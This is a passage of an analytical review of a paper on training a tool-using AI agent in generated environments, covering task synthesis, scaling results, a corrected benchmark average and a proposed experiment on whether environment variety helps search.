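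The system creates some tasks by choosing a plausible sequence of tool calls and then writing a request that needs them. For others, it writes a request and a program that solves it, which can include loops and conditions. An agent tries every task five times, and the system keeps the tasks with at least two successful or consistent runs. After training, the system can test the model on new tasks, find the kinds of task it fails, and generate more of them for practice.

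As the number of environments grew from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after 500. The web-search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. But the scores at zero environments match those of the original Qwen3-8B, before its cold-start training on 40,000 demonstrations from a stronger ByteDance model. The increases therefore seem to reflect imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

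One of the headline comparisons uses a wrong average. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8%, 50.9% and 40.0% on the three parts of τ²-Bench, a later version of τ-bench. The average is 54.6%, but the paper gives 61.8%, the average of the first two parts alone. The averages for competing models include all three. The corrected score is still well above the 38.5% of the best competing system of the same size, but it no longer beats the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 58.5%.

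The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also reports that training in about 120,000 interactive environments for its code agent improved performance on other kinds of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 similarly improved at general tool use after training on generated environments. A team could test whether such variety helps search by giving two copies of a model the same cold start and the same amount of reinforcement learning, training one on search questions alone and the other on search questions mixed with generated environments.
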